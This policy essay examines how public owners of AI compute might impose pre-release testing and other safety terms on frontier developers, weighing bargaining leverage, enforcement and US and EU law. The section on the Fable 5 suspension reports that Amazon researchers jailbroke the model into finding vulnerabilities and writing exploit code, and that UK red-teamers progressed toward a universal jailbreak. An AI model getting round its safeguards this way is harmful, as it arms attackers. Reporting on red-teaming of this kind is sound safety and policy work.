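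Debt makes this worse, because an owner that borrowed to buy the chips would have to make nine months of loan payments with no income from them. The AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of large technology companies, describes the cloud company CoreWeave as loaded with debt and almost entirely dependent on customers like Microsoft at the time of its 2025 share offering. A supplier in that position can't credibly threaten its main customer. Humain could end up in a similar position, since it wants to borrow against its customer contracts.

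A signature doesn't guarantee compliance, even in the scarce case. After signing, a developer that cares only about cost will comply if

cost of complying < chance of detection × chance that the owner acts × cost of being cut off

If breaching the terms is worth $115 million to the developer and being cut off would cost it $345 million, the chance of detection multiplied by the chance that the owner acts must exceed one third to deter a breach. An owner that detects half of all breaches and acts on half of those reaches only 25%, so the developer would do better to cheat. Reliable enforcement can make up for fairly poor monitoring, but even an owner that acts on every breach it detects must detect more than a third of them.

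This arithmetic overstates the cost of the terms to developers that already want to test their models. If a developer would have waited a month before each release anyway, the terms cost it only the $15 million for staff and audits, and it would sign even when compute is plentiful. The terms would change its conduct very little at first, but they would make the testing harder to drop when a rival is about to release something better.

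### Scarcity, suppliers and time

In mid-2026, computing capacity appeared scarce. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors that the company would not have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026 and expected the same in 2027, according to CRN's *Amazon Q2 Earnings*. He has an interest in reporting strong demand, but Amazon had also just raised its spending forecast for the year to $220 billion. A public owner with chips to rent now could ask a lot of developers in return. An owner that is still building has to guess what the market will be like when it opens, and there may be a glut by then if every other supplier has built for the same shortage.

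A developer that already uses several clouds has done much of the re-engineering needed to switch between them. If one supplier suspends it, it can move its most urgent work to the others and let less important work wait. The AI Now Institute describes a shift in partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, from exclusive deals towards mutual dependence. That shift weakens any single supplier's threat to suspend service. But a developer gains nothing by switching if the other suppliers have adopted the same term. A public owner with a tenth of the market would therefore achieve more by persuading Amazon or Microsoft to copy its testing clause than by toughening its own.

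Terms are much easier to set at signing because either side can still walk away. The owner can offer the chips to another customer, and the developer can compare offers. Once the owner has promised capacity for five years, withholding the chips to extract a new promise would breach the contract. The developer can refuse new terms and keep using the machines.

The length of the contracts determines how quickly new terms take effect. If all of an owner's contracts run for five years and expire at an even rate, safety terms adopted today will cover a fifth of its capacity after one year and two fifths after two. With one-year contracts, the terms would cover all of its capacity within a year, but customers could also leave every year. The better arrangement is probably a long contract that includes safety terms from the start and lets an outside body update the technical details.

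The owner gets another chance to set terms when a developer needs more compute. A frontier developer may need several times as much within two years, and OpenAI has tripled its capacity twice. The owner can make the new chips conditional on terms that also apply to the old ones. Anthropic's long commitments to its cloud suppliers leave less room for this.

### What private providers have done

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, hosted Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. On January 9, 2021, three days after a crowd stormed the US Capitol, AWS told Parler that it would suspend its account at the end of the next day. In the preceding weeks, AWS had sent Parler 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence and had concluded that Parler could not remove such posts effectively. The posts were public, so AWS didn't need to look inside Parler's servers.

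Parler went offline early on January 11 and sued, arguing among other things that its contract entitled it to 30 days' notice. Ten days later a federal judge in Seattle, Barbara Rothstein, declined to order AWS to restore the service while the case continued. Parler's chief executive had predicted up to a week offline, but other large providers turned the company away, and it took five weeks to return, on a smaller company's machines.

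This was a small example of the scarce case. Parler had almost no other hosts to turn to, and losing such a small customer would barely affect AWS. Yet AWS gained no lasting say over Parler's conduct, because when Parler came back with new moderation rules, another host would decide whether they were good enough.

Microsoft took longer to act against the Israeli military unit accused of storing intercepted phone calls on its cloud. In May 2025 it said a review had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. The Guardian published the allegations about the phone calls on August 6, and seven weeks later, on September 25, Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of the unit's services. By then the unit had apparently already moved the data.

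Much of the difference in speed came from what each provider could see. Anyone could read Parler's posts, while Microsoft had promised not to read its customer's files. A public owner enforcing safety terms on AI developers would usually be in Microsoft's position, with a suspicion raised by outsiders and only indirect records to check it against.

Neither customer brought in much of its provider's revenue, and neither was an AI developer. No compute provider is known to have cut off a frontier developer over safety, perhaps because it would lose so much business. The Next Web (2026) reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had promised to spend $100 billion on Amazon's cloud, AWS. A few weeks later, AWS's backlog of signed business with all its customers was $496 billion, according to Fortune (2026). If the backlog includes that whole commitment, Anthropic accounts for about a fifth of it.

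### The Fable 5 suspension

In June 2026 the US government ordered the worldwide suspension of an Anthropic model under export law because of a concern that Amazon had found. Amazon's contract with Anthropic played no known part in the suspension.

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defense. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards against misuse. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on June 12. The directive required it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both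 models for everyone. A US official also confirmed the directive, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the concern came from a jailbreak found by Amazon researchers. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. The researchers' prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations. On June 30 it lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the directive. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the end of the controls.

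Only press reports describe how the concern reached the government, and most of them rely on unnamed sources. The fullest account, *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), reports that Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak first. On June 11, Jassy mentioned it during a call with White House officials that had been arranged for another purpose, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so the same day, and also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every frontier developer's models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted officials.

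It is unclear whether Amazon tested Fable 5 on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. According to Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*, Amazon did not confirm that it had discussed Anthropic's models with officials and said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

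The two sides disagree about what happened on June 12 before the directive arrived. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. An official told Axios that the talks had gone on for hours. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government had called at 1 p.m., given the company 90 minutes to take the models down because of a "national security threat", and provided no details. In both accounts, though, the government asked Anthropic to act before ordering it to, and Anthropic did not withdraw the models until the order came.

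Anthropic objected that the finding didn't justify withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that the jailbreak was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws. Applying the same standard to every developer, it said, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company also said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

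Some evidence supports its technical claim. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who received Amazon's report from Anthropic, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. Anthropic later reported that every model it tried, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. But Anthropic ran those tests itself, and another finding was less reassuring. On the day of the release, Xander Davies, who leads red-teaming at the UK's AI Security Institute, wrote that his team had needed only a few hours to get harmful answers to single questions. *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that he also described "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behavior. Anthropic said that no tester had yet completed one.

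Anthropic changed its product by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also rejects harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, to have its own staff work alongside the testers, and to notify the government promptly of serious jailbreaks. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reports that the Commerce Department reserved the right to bring back licensing if Anthropic didn't keep its commitments. None of the better-known outlets that covered the settlement appears to have reported this.

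The episode fits the bargaining arithmetic well. By most accounts a request failed, and an order backed by criminal and civil penalties succeeded in under five hours. Anthropic could not avoid the order by switching suppliers, because it applied to the models wherever they ran. If Amazon had instead refused to run Fable 5 under a contract term, Anthropic could have kept serving it from Google's and Microsoft's machines. After the order, Anthropic accepted testing commitments much like those a public owner might want in a contract.

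The order affected other developers as well. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, and that OpenAI did so while objecting that this shouldn't become the long-term norm. A public owner that once enforced its terms against a large customer might find the next customer easier to persuade, which is a reason to consider more than the lost rent when deciding whether to suspend a customer.

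Amazon learned about the jailbreak by testing the model. Electricity and billing records would not have revealed it. Public owners could run such tests if they had the staff. But a supplier's report can have consequences beyond its control. According to Nolan, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, warned that the order could discourage developers from being open with the government about their models. Safety terms that depend on incident reports could also discourage such openness if a report can lead to a shutdown.

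### Returns

A sovereign fund usually has a duty to earn money, and it loses revenue when it suspends a customer. If it also owns shares in that customer, it loses money on those too. Amazon shows how large a cloud owner's financial interest in a customer can become. In the second quarter of 2026 it reported $53.4 billion of non-operating income, mainly from its investments in Anthropic, according to Fortune. That was more than AWS's quarterly revenue of roughly $42 billion. GeekWire puts Amazon's investment in Anthropic since 2023 at $13 billion, with up to $20 billion more planned.

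Amazon reportedly raised the alarm despite its investment, so a financial interest doesn't always keep an investor quiet. It isn't known whether Jassy expected a shutdown. Amazon also develops its own AI models, so it may have an opposing interest in slowing a competitor. Humain would have both interests if it rented chips to developers while training ALLaM.

The proposed safeguard is graduated penalties, which let an owner respond to a breach without emptying its data center. A fine brings in money, so a fund that would never suspend a customer might well impose one. In the example above, ignoring the terms saves the developer $115 million a year, or about $9.6 million a month. A penalty of 5% of the monthly bill is only $3.65 million, so the developer would pay it rather than comply. The penalty would have to exceed 13% of the bill, or 26% if the owner detects only half of the breaches.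 An owner that keeps the fines has a reason to report breaches that didn't happen, so the money should go to someone else, such as the testing body.

Graduated penalties address the problem of lost returns fairly well for ordinary breaches. They don't help with a developer determined to release a dangerous model, because only suspension would matter then, and the owner would again have to weigh its losses. A fund could set aside a reserve equal to several months' rent before signing, so that a suspension doesn't put its loans at risk.

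### National rivalry

A state may want its own developers to win. It could write terms that are easy for domestic companies and hard for foreign ones, or use pre-release testing to study a foreign competitor's model. A developer renting abroad would also have to consider that the host government might cut it off during an unrelated dispute.

The Fable 5 directive made this fear more concrete, since it barred the citizens of US allies along with everyone else. Nolan reports that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, concluded that whoever controls your infrastructure can unplug you. He was speaking about European users who depend on US models, but a US developer training on Saudi or French chips would depend on its host in the same way.

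The main safeguard is an independent assessor that, like the embedded evaluators, tells the owner only whether the developer has met the terms. The developer and the owner would have to choose the assessor together, and it should work in a country that neither controls. This protects the developer's secrets reasonably well. It does much less to prevent a shutdown, because a state can order its own company to cut the power whatever the assessor has found. A developer can limit that risk only by keeping copies of its models and enough computing capacity elsewhere, which weakens the owner's leverage over it.

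### Changes of government

A new government can drop safety terms, as the US government did with its plans for federal land, or keep the system for imposing terms and use it for other purposes. It can also leave the safety terms in place and stop enforcing them, which attracts less attention.

Published criteria help with the first two. If the contract states what the developer must do, which tests apply and what counts as a failure, a new government can't change these terms before the contract ends unless the developer agrees. Both sides can plan better, and outsiders can see any change. Fixed terms are a drawback if the criteria turn out to be wrong, which is likely over ten years of AI development. The contract can let a technical body revise the tests within limits, but then the government may try to choose its members.

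An owner that publishes its rules but not its decisions could quietly ignore breaches for years. To prevent this, it would also need to publish how many breaches it found and what it did about them, leaving out commercial details. When the contracts expire, the government of the day can set whatever new terms it likes.

### Safety terms as a political weapon

Governments can use a safety rule to punish a company they dislike. People suspected this of the Fable 5 directive from the start, because Anthropic and the administration were already in a dispute. The Pentagon had wanted a contract that allowed it to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", and Anthropic had insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When they failed to agree, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the models and labeled the company a "supply chain risk", a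 label it had never applied to a US business, according to Herrera and Nolan. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the directive. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had worked in the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the directive was an attack on Anthropic in particular or extreme caution about national security. Outsiders had no good way to settle the question, because the government gave no specific details of its concern in its letter and there was no published standard for which jailbreaks justify withdrawing a model.

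The Pentagon dispute also shows that a state's wishes may conflict with safety. As the customer, the government wanted fewer limits on how it could use the models. A government that owned the developer's compute could press for the same thing at renewal and call it a security requirement.

Published criteria would make such abuse easier to spot. After the suspension, Anthropic proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they allow, how easily someone could turn them into a real attack, and how easily others could find them. It is drafting the scheme with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A developer shouldn't score jailbreaks of its own model, but an independent assessor could do it. The main factual dispute over Fable 5 was whether weaker models could do the same things, and an independent assessor could probably have tested that in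 days.

A right of appeal can correct mistaken suspensions and some made in bad faith. The panel must rule quickly, since a suspended developer loses money every day, and the owner's government must not appoint all the panel's members. It is harder to decide whether a suspension should stay in force during the appeal, because a government could then do most of the damage before the panel rules, but lifting the suspension would let a dangerous model keep running. The emergency clause in the schedule of terms is a sensible compromise if its list of emergencies is short and the owner has to wait for the panel's ruling in every other case.

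A developer must also be willing to appeal. Anthropic's experience suggests that some may not be, even though it went to court over the Pentagon's label. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public in June 2026, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that open hostility with the administration could have stood in the way. "Companies will not screw with the White House," one person familiar with the directive told Axios. A developer that rents from a state and also needs that state's permits, contracts or investors may decide that winning an appeal isn't worth the trouble.

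## What does the law allow, and where would a statute do better?

When Amazon's cloud business cut off Parler over its users' posts, Parler had no free-speech claim against Amazon, because the US First Amendment restrains the government and not private companies. A cloud controlled by the US government or a state would have had to defend the same decision under the First Amendment.

Public shareholding doesn't always make a company part of the government. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court counted Amtrak as part of the government for free-speech purposes because Congress had created it by special law to serve public goals and the government kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. A compute company that Congress set up in the same way would face the same free-speech limits. Intel would not, because the government has a 9.9% stake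 and no board seat. The US Constitution also doesn't restrain the Saudi state when Humain rents out chips in Saudi Arabia.

One clause from the model schedule can serve as a test case. It requires the customer to give a government testing institute access to each new frontier model at least 30 days before releasing it. The narrow version covers only models that touch the owner's machines (the contact rule), while the broad version covers all the customer's frontier models (the company rule).

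### Conditions on speech

Under the doctrine of *unconstitutional conditions*, a government may not require people to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit, even one it has no duty to provide. The leading modern case is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013, available on FindLaw). Congress had offered private groups billions of dollars to fight HIV/AIDS abroad on two conditions: they could not spend the money on promoting prostitution, and they had to adopt a policy explicitly opposing it. Some groups wanted to stay neutral, partly because they feared that such a policy would make it harder to work with prostitutes on prevention. They challenged the second condition and won in the Supreme Court, six votes to two.

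Chief Justice Roberts distinguished conditions that define what a program pays for from conditions that use the money to control speech outside the program. A group barred from promoting prostitution with federal money can still say what it likes with its own, but a group that must profess a belief to get federal money can't deny that belief the rest of the time. Roberts admitted that the line was "hardly clear", since a government can describe almost any condition as part of its program.

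Justice Scalia, dissenting, considered the policy a reasonable condition for joining a program that every group was free to refuse. He thought the government could choose partners who shared its aims as long as the condition was relevant to the program, so it could not, for example, make defense contractors denounce prostitution. Under his reasoning, almost any safety condition on AI computing would stand.

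The testing clause is easier to defend than the AIDS policy, even under the majority's approach, because it requires access to a model, not a declaration of belief. It still affects speech in one respect, because the 30-day wait delays publication. Lu (2025) reports in *Compute Monitoring*, a Harvard law journal article, that courts have protected computer code that expresses ideas but have often treated purely functional code differently. Courts have not yet settled whether a model's weights are expressive or functional.

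Courts would probably uphold the narrow version, because it concerns models that use the public machines. They might not uphold the broad version. An owner that supplies a tenth of a developer's compute would be using that sale to control when the developer publishes models that never ran on the owner's machines, which is close to what Roberts described as leverage. Courts would almost certainly strike down a clause that made the developer publicly endorse the government's view of AI risk.

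A developer that pays the market price receives no subsidy, so its position differs a little from that of the AIDS groups. But the First Amendment also protects contractors. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a Kansas county could not end a trash hauler's contract to punish him for criticizing its board.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has tested how far that protection extends to AI developers, and two courts have reached opposite results. The government had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. In August 2026 a federal judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation" and found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security, according to Kelley (2026), *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit,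 a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation two to one.

Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the appeals court's reasoning on free speech. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech and that the designation harmed the company, but he found no causal link between the advocacy and the designation. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it part of a $200 million contract in July 2025 and acted only after it refused a contract term in February 2026. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not decide the free-speech question because she concluded that no statute authorized the designation.

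Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a November analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says that such petitions usually fail but that this one has a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling.

If the September ruling survives, a public owner may turn away a developer that refuses a testing clause, even if the developer's executives criticize the government, provided that the refusal is the real reason. The owner could prove this most easily if it had written the clause before any dispute began and offered every customer the same wording. Judge Henderson's opinion is a warning to federal agencies in particular, which need a statute authorizing any terms they impose.

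### When the provider is the government

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government, and often requires a warrant. It doesn't apply to a private company that looks through customers' files for its own reasons. Lu asks when a private compute provider that reports to the government becomes the government's agent. Courts disagree on the test, but several ask whether the company searched mainly to help the authorities or to serve its own interests. Facebook passed this test by stating that it had its own business reason to look for images of child abuse. Lu expects a provider would fail it if a law forced the provider to open encrypted files it had promised not to read.

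Lu's analysis covers private providers. A public owner that is part of the government under the Amtrak test can't claim to be searching for private reasons. A court would go straight to asking whether the customer could reasonably expect privacy in whatever the owner looked at.

The answer depends on the kind of information. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that people have no such expectation in the telephone numbers they dial, because they reveal those numbers to the telephone company. Lu concludes that records of compute purchases and usage logs would probably fall outside the Fourth Amendment for the same reason, while encrypted code, data and models would probably fall inside it. (Courts have not settled the second point. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption can't create a right to privacy by itself.)

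The Supreme Court has since narrowed the rule on information that people share with companies. Police investigating a credit union robbery had obtained Google's location records for phones near the scene, and in *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026) the Court ruled that this was a search, even though Google held the records. *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) reduces the new test to how sensitive the data are and whether the customer shared them because it wanted the company to see or use them.

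Billing records should still pass, since a customer expects its supplier to count the chip-hours it charges for. Detailed readings from inside the chips are more doubtful, because a customer doesn't hand them over to let the state work out what kind of model the customer is training. A company's chip activity is less intimate than a person's movements, though. Mondaq's *The Fourth Amendment Moves To The Cloud* reports that the ruling's logic could extend to other information in the cloud. A public owner that plans to classify workloads therefore has less legal certainty than it had when Lu wrote.

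A clear contract removes much of the doubt, because a customer can consent to a search. Lu finds courts divided on whether ordinary terms of service amount to consent, but many of those cases involved individuals who had probably never read the terms, whereas a frontier developer negotiates through lawyers. Courts have been skeptical of vague terms, so the contract should list the readings the owner will take, who will receive them and for what purpose.

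A clause that lets the owner inspect anything at any time may be invalid even if the developer consented to it. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest records to police on demand, because hotels had no chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before facing a penalty. An independent panel like the one in the schedule's suspension term would give AI developers that chance.

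Both versions of the testing clause would probably survive a Fourth Amendment challenge because the developer itself gives the institute access, at a time it knows in advance, and the owner does not open anyone's files. A right to read stored training data without notice would probably not survive.

Public ownership removes a free-speech obstacle to making cloud providers write decryption tools. Lu argues that a law forcing private providers to do so would compel them to speak, since their code carries out their public promises about privacy. A federal cloud has no free-speech rights to assert against the government that owns it, but its customers would keep their own Fourth Amendment claim.

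### A state that sells and regulates

The third limit applies to states but not to the federal government, so it matters for a project such as California's CalCompute. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states and with foreign countries, and courts infer that a state may not heavily burden that commerce on its own. A state that buys or sells like any other business is exempt and may choose its customers. South Dakota, for example, could reserve the cement from its state-owned plant for its residents during a shortage.

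Alaska tested how far the exemption goes. In 1980 it offered about 49 million board-feet of timber from state land on condition that the buyer partly process the logs in Alaska before shipping them out, and it charged a lower price in return. South-Central Timber, which sold unprocessed logs to Japan and had no mill in Alaska, sued. In *South-Central Timber Development v. Wunnicke* (1984), Justice White wrote that a state may set terms within the market in which it trades, here timber sales, but may not use a contract to regulate a different market, here timber processing.

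Only four of the eight justices who took part joined that passage, as the Environmental Law Reporter (1984) noted, so it is less firm than a majority holding. White also compared Alaska's sale with an earlier case, in which the Court upheld Boston's requirement that contractors on city-funded building projects hire city residents for at least half of the workforce. Boston's condition applied during a continuing relationship, but Alaska's took effect after the state had sold the logs.

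Renting out compute is more like Boston's case. The state still owns the machines while the customer uses them, so it can set conditions on their use. The 30-day wait is the weak point of the testing clause, because the customer releases its model in a market where the state sells nothing. A court could treat the wait as regulation even in the narrow version, and very likely would in the broad one.

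California could still win after losing the exemption. Alaska's rule kept work inside the state, but a safety term that treats Californian and outside developers alike would face a milder test. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), such a measure stands unless its burden on commerce clearly outweighs its local benefits. The Supreme Court applied this area of law leniently in 2023, when it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, although nearly all the farms were outside the state. Both versions would therefore probably stand, though White warned that judges look harder at state rules that burden foreign trade.

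Congress could remove this obstacle, since White accepted that it can authorize state conditions of this kind if it makes its intention unmistakably clear. It could also override state rules on AI, and putting those rules in a sales contract would not necessarily protect them. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down Wisconsin's refusal to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labor law, because the state was using its purchases to punish them. A clause protecting California's own machines against theft would look more like ordinary business than one deciding when a developer may release a model.

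### European competition and state aid

EU competition law applies to public and private companies alike when they sell services on a market. A state-owned cloud's legal position depends mostly on its market share and its prices.

Under EU law, a company with a *dominant position* may not abuse it, for instance by imposing unfair terms or treating similar customers differently. EU courts normally presume dominance at a market share of 50%, and the European Commission seldom finds it below 40%. A public provider with a quarter of the rented compute, as in the starting case of the coverage calculation, would probably be free to set its terms. If it bought a supplier with another 20%, its 45% share might make it dominant, and the law would then limit its terms. The limit is therefore more of a concern once the owner's terms cover enough compute to matter, although the relevant market could be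 wider or narrower than frontier compute.

A dominant owner could argue that safety justifies its terms, but the case law on that argument is mixed. In 1991 an EU court rejected it from Hilti, a nail gun maker that had tried to stop its customers from using other companies' nails, which it claimed were unsafe. The court reasoned that public authorities already policed dangerous products and that a dominant company should not do so on its own initiative. But in 2025, in a case about Google's Android Auto, the EU's highest court accepted that a dominant company may keep an app off its platform if the app would compromise the platform's security.

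The security term in the model schedule fits the Android Auto reasoning because it protects the owner's machines. The testing clause is closer to Hilti's argument because it concerns the harm a model might do to the rest of the world. A dominant owner would face much less legal risk if a law required the testing or formally entrusted the owner with it.

**State aid.** EU rules restrict public money that gives selected companies an advantage and distorts competition. The usual test is whether a private investor in the state's position would have made the same deal. The discount in the earlier example, 16 cents per chip-hour in exchange for a developer accepting safety terms, might not pass. A private cloud might give a large customer that discount to fill empty machines, but not to make AI safer, and the test excludes benefits that the state seeks as a public authority.

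The government would therefore have to notify the Commission of the discount and wait for approval. If it didn't, the Commission could order it to recover the discount from the developer with interest, and a cautious developer would take that risk into account. The owner could reduce the problem by charging everyone the market price and letting the government pay for the testing institute, but the developer would then have less to gain from signing.

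Investors from outside the EU face further controls. Since 2023 the Commission has been able to investigate foreign state subsidies that distort the EU market, and governments screen foreign purchases of data centers for security risks. Morgan Lewis' *Legal and National Security Hurdles Facing Sovereign Wealth Fund Investments* (2026) lists minority stakes with limited governance rights among the common ways to manage this risk. A fund that gives up governance rights to pass screening also gives up its ability to put safety terms in the company's contracts.

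**Switching clouds.** The EU's Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, gives cloud customers a right to change providers. Customers need to give at most two months' notice, and the provider must normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically impossible. From January 12, 2027, the provider may not charge for the switch itself, but it can still charge a proportionate penalty when a customer leaves a fixed-term contract early.

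These rules apply to clouds, not to a landlord that leases out a building. It is less clear how far they apply to a cluster that a provider builds for one developer, because the Act exempts custom-built services from some duties. A public cloud may still set safety terms, but it can't hold the customer's data or models until an audit is over, and it must keep the service running during the move. A developer whose model failed a test could therefore take the weights to another supplier within three months. The right to switch also reduces the owner's leverage by making it easier for the developer to leave.

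### The duty to serve everyone

Under an older tradition, some businesses are considered too important to be allowed to choose their customers. Railways, telephone companies and electricity suppliers have long had to serve everyone who pays, on reasonable terms and without unjust discrimination.

Ramzanali (2025), in *How to Regulate the Cloud*, a Vanderbilt University paper, recommends a federal law that would bring clouds closer to that model by separating cloud businesses from other businesses, requiring neutrality towards customers and making switching easier. According to the paper, Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold two-thirds of a market worth about $600 billion. The clouds' parent companies supply, compete with and invest in the same customers, and they offer private discounts that make prices hard to compare.

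A public owner that uses its machines to influence developers appears to conflict with this tradition, but a duty to serve has never meant serving people on any terms they like. Railways can refuse badly packed explosives, and an electricity company can refuse to connect a house with dangerous wiring. Ramzanali's own list includes know-your-customer checks, so his version of neutrality allows screening.

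The American telephone system shows how a safety rule can go wrong. For decades AT&T barred customers from attaching other companies' devices to its network, saying they might damage it. The rule also protected AT&T's own equipment business. US regulators overturned the ban in 1968, and in the 1970s they adopted published technical standards that any manufacturer could meet. The standards still protected the network, but AT&T no longer decided which devices could connect.

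By that standard, the testing clause is compatible with equal access if the owner publishes it, applies it to every customer whose models pass the same threshold, and leaves the testing to someone else. Treating large developers differently is not a problem in itself, since electricity suppliers also have special rules for factories. The clause violates the duty of equal access if the owner draws the threshold so that it catches one company, waives the rule for a favored customer, or exempts its own models. Humain, for example, would have to submit its own model, ALLaM, to the same tests once it crossed the threshold.

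A discount for safe conduct can also satisfy the duty if every developer that meets the conditions gets it. Terms unrelated to the model's danger, such as a promise to hire local staff, are harder to reconcile with the duty.

Utility rules would change how the public owner could impose safety terms. A supplier with a duty to serve can't use a developer's shortage of chips to get stricter terms, and it can disconnect a customer only for reasons its published rules allow. But a regulator could approve one testing clause and apply it to Amazon, Microsoft and Google as well, so none of them could win customers by leaving it out.

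### Contract or statute

A statute can also reach developers that rent little or no computing power, such as Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. The EU already applies its AI Act to them. The table compares the testing clause with the main rules as of late 2026.

| Rule | Who it binds | Testing | Largest penalty | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for models with systemic risk | Developers that offer such models in the EU, wherever they train them | Developers must test their own models, and the Commission can run its own evaluations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can also restrict or recall a model | The Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 |
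| California's frontier AI law | Large frontier developers | Developers publish their safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Similar to California, with incident reports due within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
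| US executive order of June 2026 | Nobody; it is voluntary | Up to 30 days of government access before release | None | In force |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Six companies that signed it, without legal force | Internal controls and an outside auditor | None | Signed September 29 |
| Public owner's testing clause | Its own customers | 30 days with a government institute before release | Whatever the contract sets, up to loss of the compute | No public owner has adopted it |

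Illinois has passed its own law. New York has required developers to register since November, according to WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026).

None of the binding rules requires a developer to hand each new model to an outside tester and wait. The EU comes closest, because the Commission can demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it, but developers don't need its approval before release. The testing clause would therefore add a requirement even for developers that the AI Act already covers.

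A contract can also take effect sooner. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the EU adopted it in 2024, and the power to fine model developers took effect two years later. California's governor vetoed a broader bill in 2024 before signing the current law in 2025. An owner could put a testing clause in the next contract it signs, and specify the tests, deadlines and security standard in more detail than legislators usually attempt. But the clause would reach developers one contract at a time, instead of applying to all of them at once as a statute does.

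A statute is generally better for enforcement, because a regulator doesn't lose rent when it punishes a developer. A fine costs the Commission little beyond staff and lawyers. For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum EU fine would be $600 million, well above the cost of being cut off in the earlier example, even when compute was scarce.

The US state laws are much weaker in this respect. A fine of $1 million or $3 million is a small fraction of what the developer in the example saved by ignoring the terms. Courts could add up fines for several violations, and bad publicity would also hurt, but a contract penalty tied to the monthly bill could deter breaches better if the owner reliably detected them.

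A statute also faces legal limits. Courts have more reason to protect a developer from a law than from a contract, which it can decline. Lu explains that US courts usually accept laws that require businesses to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts, as long as the burden isn't undue. A duty to report the time and size of a training run would probably qualify. A duty on cloud providers to judge whether a customer's model could help hackers might not, because that judgment is partly opinion. A law that delayed every release by 30 days would invite a stronger free-speech challenge than the narrow contract clause.

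The federal government has so far avoided that fight by asking developers for access instead of requiring it. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order encouraging frontier developers to give the government access to their models for 30 days before release. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, and the final text explicitly rules out licensing or preclearance, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). If the Energy Department wrote the 30-day clause into a lease at Oak Ridge, the tenant could argue that it amounted to preclearance. The department could reply that the developer has to wait for a report but doesn't need anyone's approval. That reply would be weaker if the lease also let the department forbid the release.

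The September accord has more signatories but is no stronger, since none of them faces a legal penalty for ignoring it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

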